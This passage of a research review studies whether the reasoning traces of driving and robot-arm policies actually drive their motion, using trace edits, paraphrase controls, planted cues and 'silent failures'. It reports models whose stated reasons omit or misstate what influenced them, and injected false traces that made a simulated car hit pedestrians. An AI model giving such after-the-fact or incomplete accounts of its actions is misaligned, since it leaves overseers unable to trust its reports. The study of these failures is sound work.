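| **Paraphrase leaves the motion alone** | the policy ignores the trace or picks out keywords | the policy may be following the meaning |
| **Paraphrase changes the motion** | the policy reacts to particular words in any order | the policy reacts to wording, and perhaps also to meaning |

Scrambling is the less reliable of the two edits, because some meaning survives it. The words "pedestrian the for stop" still suggest stopping. Reordering larger units can also leave a text model's accuracy unchanged. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), OLMo-3.1-32B scored 78% on a mathematics competition whether or not the lines of its trace were in order. With random tokens instead, the models in the study scored at most 13%.

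It therefore helps to add a test in which the researcher changes what the trace tells the robot to do and checks whether the robot's motion changes to match. Lanham and colleagues instead used their paraphrase test to look for information hidden in a text model's wording.

### Agreement between trace and driving

VLADriveBench, a test suite that Nguyen and colleagues at Uber published in June 2026, scores how well a driving policy's trace agrees with its motion, then replaces the trace to see whether the motion changes. They ran ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scenario had clear weather, no background traffic and one relevant feature: a pedestrian standing in, walking along or crossing the road; a stopped car in the policy's own lane or the next one; a red or green light; or a stop sign. The lights and signs each appeared at three kinds of junction.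 Every policy drove each scenario three times.

Three language models labelled the action stated in each trace, and the team used the majority label. The models' labels almost always matched a human annotator's on 200 samples. An ambiguous trace or motion could have more than one label. A trace about maintaining speed counted as "maintain" or "accelerate" if the car was doing at least 5 metres per second, and only as "accelerate" if it was slower. To label the motion, the team compared the car's speed with its controller's target speed. Above walking pace, a difference of more than 10% counted as accelerating or decelerating, and a smaller one counted as either maintaining speed or changing it in that direction. The trace and motion agreed if they shared at least one label. The team averaged the results over one-metre stretches of road so that a long wait at a red light wouldn't dominate.

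ORION's traces agreed with its motion 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Agreement fell to 40% for Alpamayo R1 close to crossing pedestrians, and to 13% for Alpamayo 1.5 as it approached a stopped car. With every scenario and distance weighted equally, the averages are about 89% for ORION, 78% for R1 and 77% for 1.5. ORION didn't lead when a pedestrian was in the lane, where both Alpamayo versions scored 99% or more.

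Timing explains some of Alpamayo's low scores. It tends to brake early, and its trace still calls for deceleration when the car is already moving very slowly. At speeds between 2 and 4 metres per second, Alpamayo 1.5's planned motion counted as "maintain" in all but one of 2,125 stretches of road, regardless of the action given in the trace.

ORION's traces were the least accurate about the scene. When a pedestrian was in the lane, between half and 72% of its traces mentioned something that wasn't there, compared with about a fifth of Alpamayo's. In a manual check of 126 ORION traces, 14% contained contradictions. Yet ORION would have seemed the most trustworthy if judged by agreement alone.

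### Scrambled and repeated words in ORION

On roads with no obstacles, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all three of ORION's answers (on the scene, the important objects and the driving decision) before the planning step. Their re-injection control left Alpamayo's path exactly the same and moved ORION's by less than 2 millimetres over three seconds, so the editing procedure itself had almost no effect on the paths.

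The scrambling test used a trace that ORION had written just before braking. The text gives no reason to brake. It describes a clear road with one distant car, and recommends keeping speed and staying in lane. When ORION received this trace at every step of a drive, the distance it planned to cover in the next three seconds shrank by 0.437 metres on average. The reduction was 0.429 metres when the words of each answer were shuffled, and 0.846 metres when every word was replaced by "depicts".

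The table gives results from a larger set of runs, including some in which the team wrote traces that called for a particular action. The planned distances were measured open loop and the speeds closed loop.

| Trace given to ORION | Planned distance, urban road | Planned distance, suburban road | Average speed, urban road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | no change | no change | 6.45 m/s |
| Written before braking | −0.43 m | −0.31 m | 5.43 m/s |
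| The same, words shuffled | −0.42 m | −0.24 m | 5.41 m/s |
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.19 m | +0.09 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Stop for an animal | +0.21 m | +0.12 m | 8.15 m/s |
| Stop for a red light | +0.22 m | +0.13 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Accelerate | +0.17 m | +0.12 m | 6.35 m/s |
| "depicts", 3 times per answer | +0.23 m | +0.26 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "depicts", 100 times per answer | −1.22 m | −2.44 m | 4.17 m/s |
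| "depicts", 150 times per answer | −3.72 m | −5.32 m | 3.53 m/s |

A trace that called for stopping for a false pedestrian made ORION drive faster, by about as much as three repetitions of a meaningless word did. ORION's speed would have stayed the same if it had ignored the pedestrian, which would have been reasonable because the camera images didn't show one.

The length of the text matters, since more repetitions mostly led to a shorter path. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the trace that called for acceleration and the one written before braking are both roughly 125 words long and had opposite effects on the planned distance. The scene description was especially influential. At many steps, the braking trace lost its effect when the description was changed but kept it when the objects and the decision were changed, even though a person would look to those two for the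 reason behind the braking.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's trace affects its path through learned patterns that have nothing to do with meaning. The high agreement would then occur because the trace and the path both depend on the same camera images. The evidence is strong for the texts they tried, and ORION's training data came from CARLA, the same simulator, so unfamiliar scenery doesn't explain the result. But they scrambled only one trace, in one fixed order, and the scrambled version matched the original less closely on the suburban road. ORION might still follow the meaning of other traces.

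### False obstacles in Alpamayo

Alpamayo's traces are single sentences, so Nguyen and colleagues replaced them with sentences of the same kind. One was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear. The others were instructions to stop for a pedestrian or a stationary car blocking the lane, though the road was empty in every case.

| Trace given to Alpamayo 1.5 | Planned distance over 2 s, urban road | Planned distance over 2 s, suburban road | Distance actually driven after 5.9 s, urban road (95% interval) |
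|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | no change | no change | −0.6 m (−1.2 to 0.0) |
| Accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.23 m | +0.2 m (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.33 m | −14.9 m (−21.9 to −7.9) |
| Stop for a car | −0.39 m | −0.33 m | −20.1 m (−23.0 to −17.1) |

Here the path changed in the direction the words implied. Each false reason to stop had a small effect on a single prediction, but the effect built up as the vehicle drove. With the false car in its reasoning trace, the vehicle was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after two seconds and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds.

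The trace telling the car to accelerate made no detectable difference to the urban drive, perhaps because the car was already free to go. It mattered more on the suburban road, where Alpamayo 1.5 normally got stuck because its own traces described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. The model finished none of its four attempts with its own traces, but finished every time with the trace about accelerating.

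These results show that Alpamayo 1.5 follows the decision in its trace, at least in these conditions, but not that it follows the reason. Both braking sentences begin with "Stop" and shortened the planned path by similar amounts, so the word "Stop" alone could account for the effect. Nguyen and colleagues report no tests of Alpamayo with shuffled or paraphrased traces to rule this out. A sentence such as "Do not stop for the car, because it is parked off the road" would be a good test, since it keeps the keyword and reverses the decision.

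The same sentences had a weaker effect on Alpamayo R1. Text about accelerating lengthened its planned path by 0.05 metres, while text about the pedestrian and the car shortened it by 0.04 and 0.07 metres respectively. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on Alpamayo 1.5 to its extra reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but the two models also have different backbones and training data, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these three differences.

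The trace's effect also depended on what the cameras showed. The team put obstacles on the simulated road and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's traces throughout with a false one, in which the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own traces, the car always stopped. With the false one, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false trace had no effect. Four trials per condition are enough to show that text can override the camera input, but too few to determine how visible an obstacle must be to prevent this.

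All these effects may be larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on its own recordings of real driving, but licensing restrictions kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing it on similar data. The artificial images from the CARLA simulator probably made the cameras less useful to the policy and the text more influential. Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper limits but expect the directions of the effects to hold, because the decoder attends to the reasoning trace whatever the images look like. But this architecture only makes it possible for the trace to influence the policy, so the directions also need testing on real footage.

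### Paraphrase as a control in driving

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, later ran a test with real footage and true paraphrases, editing the traces of four driving policies. They tested the Alpamayo models on 349 recorded events from an NVIDIA dataset, in the format those models normally receive, and ORION on 799 scenes from another collection of real driving. They tested the fourth policy, AutoVLA, on both collections. AutoVLA writes a structured trace and then outputs its path as tokens in the same stream.

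For each scene s, a language model paraphrased the policy's trace, and the team measured how far each edit moved the path beyond the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ(s) = d_edit(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

Each d is the average distance between the path after the altered trace and the path after the policy's own trace. If a policy reacts equally to any change of wording, Δ will be close to zero.

Two of the edits removed the content, by deleting the trace or replacing it with dots. The other three changed the decision, by having a language model rewrite it, reversing it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene.

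| Policy | Deleted | Dots | Rewritten | Reversed | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 0.67 m | 0.44 m | 0.26 m | 0.04 m | 0.11 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | −0.02 m | 0.11 m | 0.02 m |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 0.07 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.10 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m | 0.48 m |

Alpamayo 1.5 was the only one of the four models to respond strongly to all three changes of decision. Deleting its trace moved the path hardly more than a paraphrase did, so a removal test would have missed this response. The result supports VLADriveBench's finding on data the model was built for, and the template reversal makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to unfamiliar wording. The text still had far less influence than the cameras, since the most effective edit moved the path about a fifth as far as blanking out the images did.

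Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase, although the template reversal had some effect. A rewritten decision affected R1 strongly, but a reversed or borrowed one affected it only weakly, which is hard to reconcile with R1 responding to meaning in general.

The KAIST team also found that how often a model's driving agreed with its trace didn't match how much the trace influenced the driving. AutoVLA finished on the side its trace named, left or right, in 66 of 74 cases on the NVIDIA data. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155, about what chance would give. Part of the gap between the models may come from the measure, because a car that nudges left within a lane that bends right can still finish to the right of where it started. But these scores don't show that AutoVLA relies more on the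 meaning of its trace than Alpamayo 1.5 does.

The study reports each effect after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase, but doesn't give the size of the paraphrase effect. Alpamayo 1.5 clearly responds to more than wording, but its path might also shift noticeably when only the wording changes. The distances also don't indicate direction, so they can't show whether a car told to go left went left. VLADriveBench provides that evidence for braking and accelerating, but not for steering.

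One result in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. Alpamayo 1.5 was given five contradictory traces, including an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn, and its predicted path stayed nearly the same. This held even with the camera images and the record of recent motion removed, so a clearly visible scene can't explain it. The test covered only one scene, which is weak evidence compared with 349 events. The benchmark's standard prompts also ask the model to write out its path as text. If this test used the same prompts, it bypassed the decoder that steers the car.

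### Seven corruptions of DeepThinkVLA's trace

The first version of Trinh and colleagues' paper, from March 2026, has the broadest comparison of trace edits on robot arms. They corrupted DeepThinkVLA's traces in seven ways across all 40 LIBERO tasks, with 2,400 attempts per condition, and kept the instruction and images correct. The policy normally succeeded in 95.4% of attempts.

| Corruption | Effect on success |
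|---|---|
| Object names swapped for others | −8.3 points overall, −19.3 on LIBERO-Goal |
| Sentences put in random order | within 2 points in every suite |
| Direction words reversed, such as left and right | within 2.5 points in every suite |
| Half of the tokens replaced at random | under 1 point overall, −4.4 on LIBERO-Goal |
| All tokens replaced at random (the most extreme of several graded doses) | −5.3 points overall, −16.5 on LIBERO-Goal |
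| Filler tokens | within 2 points in every suite |
| Plausible but wrong rewrite by a language model | −0.5 points overall |

Wrong object names hurt performance the most. Reordering the sentences had little effect, but this is weak evidence that the policy is insensitive to meaning, because a typical trace lists where a few objects are and then gives the next step, which a reader would understand in any order. Shuffling the words within each sentence, as in the ORION test, would have been a more demanding test.

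The reversed direction words are more revealing because they made the trace false. The arm presumably located objects with its cameras and did not need phrases such as "top-left". But success rates may hide smaller effects. On LIBERO-Goal, attempts with swapped object names took 36% more steps, which Trinh and colleagues interpreted as hesitation even in successful attempts. Reversed directions might also have briefly sent the hand the wrong way before the next images corrected it.

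Random tokens did little harm except on LIBERO-Goal, where success fell as their share rose, from 96.7% with none to 95.3% with a quarter, 92.3% with half, 86.0% with three quarters and 80.2% when every token was random. The overall loss lies between the results that Karnik and colleagues and Yin and colleagues reported for nonsense text, and the mixture of tasks could explain part of the difference between those two results.

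Trinh and colleagues originally concluded that the action decoder depends on the object names in the trace. The filler result may contradict this, but the first and current versions of the paper describe the filler differently. In the first version, it replaced the entire trace. If so, the arm did just as well with no object names as with correct ones, and names matter only when they are wrong. In the current version, the filler was added to the trace and every object name stayed in place. If so, the result shows only that extra text is harmless.

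The team asked the language model to rewrite the traces so that they referred to the wrong target objects. The rewrites had a weak effect, which the team explained by noting that they still mentioned things in the scene. But in the team's later recordings of the stove task, the arm went wrong only when the trace named something it could find on the table, so a rewrite that names the wrong visible object should be especially misleading. Perhaps the rewrites often left the right target somewhere in the text. Counting the objects they named would show whether they did.

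The current version appropriately keeps six of the seven corruptions in an appendix and presents them as earlier observations, not as tests. The comparison shows which edits lowered success, but it included no paraphrase, so it can't show how much rewording alone would reduce success.

### A paraphrase test for robot arms

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a paraphrase test on the reasoning trace of a manipulation policy. Researchers have tested paraphrased instructions, and the results suggest that wording can matter a great deal. *RoboThink* (2026) reports that a policy failed about half of its attempts when given reworded instructions, such as "The stove needs to be on now" instead of "turn on the stove".

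*Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) defines paraphrases by breaking an instruction into five slots: the action, the object, the relation, the target and any attribute such as colour. A paraphrase keeps all five, and a minimal change of meaning alters exactly one. The same scheme would suit the part of DeepThinkVLA's trace that states the next step, as long as the descriptions of other objects stayed fixed.

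Ordinary synonyms need care because a swap that sounds close enough in conversation could change which object the robot should pick up or how it should move. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which studies models that grade robot behaviour, rejects paraphrases that change "orange" to "amber", "block" to "brick", or "place" to "drop".

The safest paraphrases may come from the policy itself. A researcher could sample several traces for the same image and keep those whose slots all match. These would differ in wording but stay in the policy's own style, which a language model's rewrite might not. The paraphrases and the one-slot changes should also be about equally long, because ORION was so sensitive to length.

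With o for the observation, z for the original trace, z⁺ for a paraphrase and z′ for a trace with one slot changed, the researcher would compare

P = average of ‖a(o, z⁺) − a(o, z)‖

M = average of ‖a(o, z′) − a(o, z)‖

where a is the action chunk, and every trace, including the original, goes through the same editing procedure. P should be small and M clearly larger. Reporting the two separately would show the effect of wording that the driving study subtracts out. Because M has no direction, the researcher would also need to record which object the hand approaches, and the changed trace should name something that is actually on the table.

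The test also needs a scrambled version of each changed trace. Suppose "pick up the bowl" is changed to "pick up the wine bottle", and the arm reaches for the bottle. If it still reaches for the bottle when the words are in random order, it may be responding only to the object's name. A trace that names both objects, such as "pick up the wine bottle and leave the bowl", would then show whether the arm can identify which one to take.

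## Undisclosed cues and reasons given after the fact

Editing a reasoning trace shows whether the robot's motion depends on the text. The planted-cue test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced for text models, checks for influences that the text leaves out.

In a text model the cue can be a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A camera image contains no such hint, so for a robot the cue must be something that predicted the right motion during training without being a reason for it. Suppose a blue towel lay on the table whenever a person demonstrated moving a cup to the left. If the robot later moves a cup left because it sees the towel, but the only reason in its trace is that the left target is free, the towel is an undisclosed cue.

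As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run this complete test on a robot policy. Separate studies have shown that such cues can control a robot's motion, and that models answering questions about images often don't mention visual cues.

### Cues that control the motion

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, planted cues in the demonstrations used to train several VLA policies. Each experiment had two tasks, and each task had its own camera angle, background colour or cup colour. At test time, they paired the instruction for one task with the cue for the other and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the cue.

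| Cue | Policy | Success when cue and instruction agree | Success when they conflict | Followed the cue when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle, simulated | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Camera angle, simulated | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Background colour, simulated | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Cup colour, real robot | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel, real robot | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

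SmolVLA is a small open policy, and SmolVLA-V1 is the same design with an older vision-language backbone. On the real robot, cup colour alone rarely misled SmolVLA-V1, but adding a blue towel to the background of one task's demonstrations misled it every time. Each real-robot result comes from a single trained policy and 40 conflicting trials. MiniVLA, the policy used in the ECoT-Lite simulations, followed the camera angle in nearly every conflicting trial. None of the policies wrote a trace in these experiments, so the results don't show what a trace would have mentioned.

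*APT* (2026) explains why training allows such shortcuts. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the image is known, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

In Gerigk and colleagues' demonstrations, the camera angle identified the task, so the right-hand side of the bound was zero. A policy that ignored the instruction could therefore fit the data as well as one that used it, but the bound doesn't imply that every policy will ignore the instruction. SmolVLA learned from the same demonstrations as π0 and never followed the camera angle, although it rarely completed the instructed task either.

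A cue can also remain inside the network without controlling the arm, so finding it there doesn't show that the policy acts on it. Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method that reduced π0's use of the camera angle from 99% to 0%, yet a simple classifier could still identify the task from the policy's internal image representation.

The instruction can be a cue too. According to *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), an instruction can select a familiar trajectory or location from the demonstrations, while vision only adjusts how the policy carries it out. If someone moved a wine bottle, such a policy might describe the bottle's new position correctly and still reach towards the old one. If the bottle were in its usual place, a trace describing its position would look like a good explanation of the reach.

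A driving model's strongest cue may be the car's own recent motion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on about 50,000 samples of real driving, leaving out different inputs each time. Removing the car's current state, history and navigation goal lowered planning scores sharply, while removing the reasoning traces made little difference. A model given only this state, history and goal information as text, without camera images or traces, matched or outperformed one given all the inputs.

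Recent motion, unlike a towel, is relevant to planning. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in the next second, so any sensible planner uses its speed. But if the planned path mostly continues the recent motion, a trace that attributes the path to a pedestrian or a traffic light is misleading. Song and colleagues propose changing the recorded speed or position slightly and measuring how much the planning score drops, which requires no retraining. Scoring the traces from the same runs would show whether they mention the influence of recent motion.

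### Visual cues in question-answering models

Vision-language models often leave out what influenced their answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that models rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image, but mentioned explicit cues in the text more often. This was true even of models specialised for reasoning.

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) measured, on the same questions, how often models followed a cue and how often they mentioned it. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified an eight-sided polygon as purple. When marks in the image indicated "red" as the answer, it answered red and didn't mention the marks. The main comparison used 50 polygon scenes for which the model had answered correctly without a cue.

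| Misleading cue | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks in the image and a text hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Adding the text hint made the model disclose more, but also answer wrongly more often. Most of the extra disclosure was about the text hint. Of the 49 wrong answers given with both cues present, 35 had traces that mentioned only the text hint, and eight had traces that mentioned the marks. A single disclosure score would have hidden this difference, which matters for robots because most of their cues are visual.

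The results varied widely across models and tasks. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. The tasks differ, so the two models can't be ranked from these figures. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't test whether the models could identify the marks when asked, so the models may have left some marks unmentioned because they didn't notice them.

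*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests explanations without planting a cue. An image editor removes one object from a photograph, and the test checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the object. As a control, the same editor processes the photograph without removing anything. Across eight models, explanations sometimes omitted an object whose removal substantially changed the answer probabilities, and sometimes mentioned objects whose removal hardly changed them.

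Explanations written after the answer tracked the size of these changes better than those written before it, so a reason given after a decision can still be informative about that decision.

### Blurred cameras and unchanged traces

The closest published test on a driving policy checks whether the path and the trace change together when the camera image is changed. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo R1 three times on each of 100 recorded driving clips, with different random seeds, for 300 runs. They then blurred the front camera's images and covered 10% of their area with a rectangle, which gave 265 valid comparisons.

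| | Path changed | Path unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace changed** | 221 | 5 |
| **Trace unchanged** | 38 | 1 |

Mayumu and colleagues call the 38 cases in which only the path changed "silent failures". These cases make up 14.3% of the total, and anyone monitoring the car through its traces would have missed the change. The team uses "faithful" for the 221 cases in which the path and the trace both changed.

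Alpamayo's randomness makes both labels doubtful. In 88 of the 100 clips, the three unblurred runs didn't all produce the same trace, even though only the seed differed. In each of those clips, at least two of the three pairs of runs differ, so the chance that two unblurred runs of a clip differ is between 59% and 88%. With blur, the trace changed in 85% of comparisons, which is within that range, so the blur may have had no effect on the traces.

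The paths also vary between samples of the same input. Mayumu and colleagues sampled two paths for each blurred input and reported an average standard deviation of 0.978 metres. The two paths were therefore about 1.4 to 2 metres apart on average, depending on which version of the formula they used. They don't say how far a path had to move to count as changed. With a low threshold, almost every path would count as changed whether or not the camera was blurred.

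In the table, the two kinds of change appear unrelated. The path changed in 97.8% of the cases where the trace changed and in 97.4% of the cases where it didn't. If the two were independent, we would expect 38.1 silent failures, and there were 38. The 14.3% may just be how often Alpamayo happened to write the same sentence twice. It tends to reuse sentences, and its 300 original runs contained only 158 distinct traces.

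The experiment can't separate the effect of the blur from the effect of sampling, though this doesn't mean the traces are faithful. A better version would compare blurred runs with an equal number of reseeded, unblurred runs and count a path as changed only if it moved further than reseeding usually moves it. Using the same decoder noise in each pair would remove one source of variation. This is feasible, since Nguyen and colleagues' re-injection control reproduced Alpamayo's path exactly.

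Even with those controls, a change in both outputs wouldn't establish faithfulness, because the new trace might not describe what changed the path. Mayumu and colleagues also suggest that a perfectly faithful trace adds no information about the path once the scene is known. A policy could meet that condition by ignoring its trace. It could also fail the condition despite always doing what it wrote, if it sometimes decided to yield and sometimes to proceed in the same scene.

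The study also used keyword matching to compare the original traces with the scene and the planned path. Traces and paths always matched on keeping to the lane or nudging sideways. Where the trace included a stop, however, 37.9% of the paths didn't end at a near standstill, although a car can begin to brake without stopping within the six seconds the path covers.

In 94 of 282 runs, the trace omitted a pedestrian who was near the car, defined as up to 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side. NVIDIA's training traces are meant to include only what caused the driving decision, so leaving out a person walking along the pavement may be correct. Scoring such omissions fairly requires knowing which pedestrians affected the car's driving.

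### Objects that matter and objects that stand out

CausalDriveBench, a benchmark that Chembu and colleagues built from real driving scenes, sorts visible objects by their effect on the car. An object is active if removing it would change what the car is doing, like a green light that lets the car proceed. It is dormant if it has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. Any other visible road user, such as a van parked out of the way, is a distractor.

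The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these objects, and random guessing would score about 45.8% overall. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving policies and three general vision-language models. The table pairs the driving policies Alpamayo and OpenREAD with general models that share their language backbones.

| Model | All questions | Active objects | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2, general model | 70.6% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
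| Alpamayo 1.5, driving policy | 36.9% | 46.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, general model | 66.0% | 56.7% | 73.5% |
| OpenREAD, driving policy | 63.8% | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| ORION, driving policy | 57.3% | 30.3% | 78.1% |

Eight of the ten driving policies did 9 to 24 points better on active objects than on distractors, while two of the three general models did worse. Chembu and colleagues conclude that training on driving leads models to attribute the car's behaviour to conspicuous but irrelevant objects. If such a policy writes that it is slowing for a parked van, a reader may believe it because the van is plainly visible.

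Some of the gap may come from a tendency to say yes, which would raise a model's score on active objects and lower it on distractors if the correct answers about distractors are mostly no. The scoring also marks an answer wrong if the software can't read it, which could help explain why Alpamayo scored below chance. ORION got every four-option question wrong, apparently because of its output format.

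More importantly, the benchmark's questions are about what caused the recorded car's behaviour, not what caused the model's own path. A model might correctly label the parked van irrelevant and still steer differently when the van is there. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated (−0.1) with how closely their paths matched the recorded ones. That result compares two skills across a small group of models, so it can't show whether any particular trace is faithful.

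The labels are also judgements, because nobody could repeat the original drive with a van removed. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the causal role of each object. People then reviewed all 3,189 scenes and corrected 46% of them. They reclassified 1,739 objects as distractors, and only 314 from distractors to causes. Even a strong model therefore tended to label objects as causes when reviewers did not. Similar models also write the reasoning that robot policies learn from.

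### Training on reasons for recorded motion

The model that writes training traces is usually shown what the robot or driver did next. Foutter and colleagues trained their driving planner on explanations written by Gemini, which received the next six seconds of driving as an overhead plot, a speed chart and a red line on the camera image. They prompted Gemini to explain the manoeuvre as a response to the scene, without mentioning the plot, the chart or the line.

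The rule is sensible because the planner won't have those aids when it drives. But it also means the training explanations depend on an undisclosed cue, since the recorded path helps determine which reason Gemini gives and the explanation never mentions it.

Other teams also have models explain actions that are already fixed. In *Where to Look* (2026), which trains models to navigate to a target view, the labelling model must explain why the expert's action is correct and may not name an alternative. In *Do What You Say* (2025), Gemini watches videos of completed robot tasks and divides them into written sub-plans. *EgoLAP* reports that the labelling model wrote reasoning better grounded in the scene when it was shown the robot's upcoming action than when it was given images alone.

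Suppose a driver slows down because she thinks she has missed her turning, and there is a van ahead. A labelling model whose input shows the van and the falling speed will probably label the slowdown as keeping a distance from the van. A policy trained on this example learns to produce that explanation in similar scenes, although the van had nothing to do with the driver's decision.

The training objective doesn't distinguish deciding from justifying. With o, z and a for the observation, trace and action as before, let q(z | a, o) be the probability that the labelling model writes z after seeing the observation and the recorded action. A policy that imitates the data perfectly writes traces with probability

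p(z | o) = Σₐ p(a | o) q(z | a, o)

where the sum covers the actions a demonstrator might have taken. The policy could produce these probabilities by internally settling on a likely action and then writing a reason to suit it. Or it could learn which features of a scene go with which sentences, and let the sentence guide the action. Both policies would write the same traces, so imitating the data gives no reason to prefer the second.

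Labelling with hindsight can nevertheless make a policy rely more on its trace. Two drivers might pass an obstacle on different sides in identical conditions. The labelling model's input includes the side each driver chose, so the trace it produces contains information about the motion that the images lack. During training, a policy can use that information to predict the action better. The annotation method therefore casts more doubt on the stated reason than on the stated decision, because a policy could follow the words "pass on the left" and still have no real basis for the accompanying explanation.

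Checking the traces by hand doesn't solve this. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write their traces, with the driver's future path as one of its inputs. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of them and sent back only two. The reviewers could judge whether an explanation fitted the scene and the path, but they couldn't know why the driver had acted.

Some teams limit what information may be used for labelling. The labelling prompt for *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), a driving policy that revises its own proposed actions, forbids any knowledge beyond what is visible in the footage. NVIDIA's annotators mark possible causes before they see the driver's decision. Rules like these can keep causes the policy couldn't have seen out of a trace, but they can't ensure that the cited cause is the one that mattered, because several visible causes may fit the same motion.

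Reinforcement learning may strengthen the tendency to justify actions after the fact. Alpamayo is rewarded when its reasoning trace and path are consistent, which it can achieve by changing the path to follow the trace or by writing a trace that suits the path it would have taken anyway. Chembu and colleagues suspect that this reward explains why Alpamayo scores 33.7 points below a related general-purpose model on their questions. OpenREAD, which is rewarded separately for correct answers and accurate paths, loses only 2.3 points. The evidence for their explanation comes from three driving policies trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody has tested it by retraining one of them with the reward used for another.

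### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues looked for signs of such a disconnect by comparing Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. They ran both versions on the same 200 samples from a public validation set. For each sample, an annotator judged whether the two traces differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene. Separately, the team recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's, both laterally and longitudinally.

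If reinforcement learning improved the driving by improving the reasoning, the paths should have improved mostly where the traces did. Sideways error fell most reliably in those cases, but it also fell when both traces fitted the scene equally badly, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier version's trace. When the two traces were of similar quality, lengthways error fell by a similar amount whether or not they fitted the scene. The earlier version did better only where the trace had changed and neither trace fitted the scene.

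Training evidently improved the path without requiring a better explanation from the model. We would expect this if Alpamayo computed much of its motion without relying on its stated reasons. But Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, and several other explanations fit the results.

The simplest explanation is that the later version got better at carrying out the same decision. Both versions might write "slow down for the curve" and follow it, with the later one braking more smoothly. The path would improve while the trace stayed the same, and the trace could be faithful in both cases. Judging whether a trace fits the scene also doesn't show whether it influenced the motion.

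The team also divided the samples into six categories, leaving an average of only 33 in each. With 33 samples, a true 50% win rate could easily appear as anything from about 33% to 67%. Reseeding alone changed Alpamayo R1's traces in most of Mayumu and colleagues' clips, so some differences between the two versions' traces may come from sampling noise rather than training.

A more direct test would be to swap the traces, having each version plan a path from its own trace and from the other's, with the same images and decoder noise. If the later version kept its advantage when using the earlier version's traces, the improvement wouldn't depend on better text. If the earlier version drove better with the later version's traces, at least part of the improvement would have come through the reasoning.

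### A planted-cue experiment for a robot arm

The missing experiment could combine Gerigk and colleagues' towel with a policy that writes a trace, such as ECoT. Two copies of the policy would learn to move a cup to the left or right target. The towel would appear in all of the first copy's demonstrations for the left target and none for the right, but in half of the second copy's demonstrations for each target. Everything else, including how the traces were written, would be the same.

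Both copies would also need some demonstrations in which the towel is relevant to the task, such as an instruction to put the cup on it. A text model already has words for most cues, but a robot policy trained on a narrow set of traces might never have learned to cite a towel as a reason. Without those demonstrations, the policy's failure to mention the towel would be weak evidence about its faithfulness.

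At test time, the instruction would always be to move the cup right. The robot would run many times with the towel and many times without it, using a range of random seeds. Let f₁ be the share of runs with the towel in which the robot goes left, f₀ the same share without the towel, and k the share of runs with the towel in which the robot goes left and its trace gives the towel as a reason. The disclosure score is then

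D = k / (f₁ − f₀)

Suppose the robot goes left in 65% of runs with the towel and 5% of runs without it, and in 12% of runs with the towel it both goes left and cites the towel. The towel raises the rate of going left by 60 percentage points, so D is 12/60, or 0.2. If the two rates, f₁ and f₀, are about equal, the cue hasn't worked and there is nothing to disclose. Using left and right as the outcomes removes the need to decide how far a path must move to count as changed.

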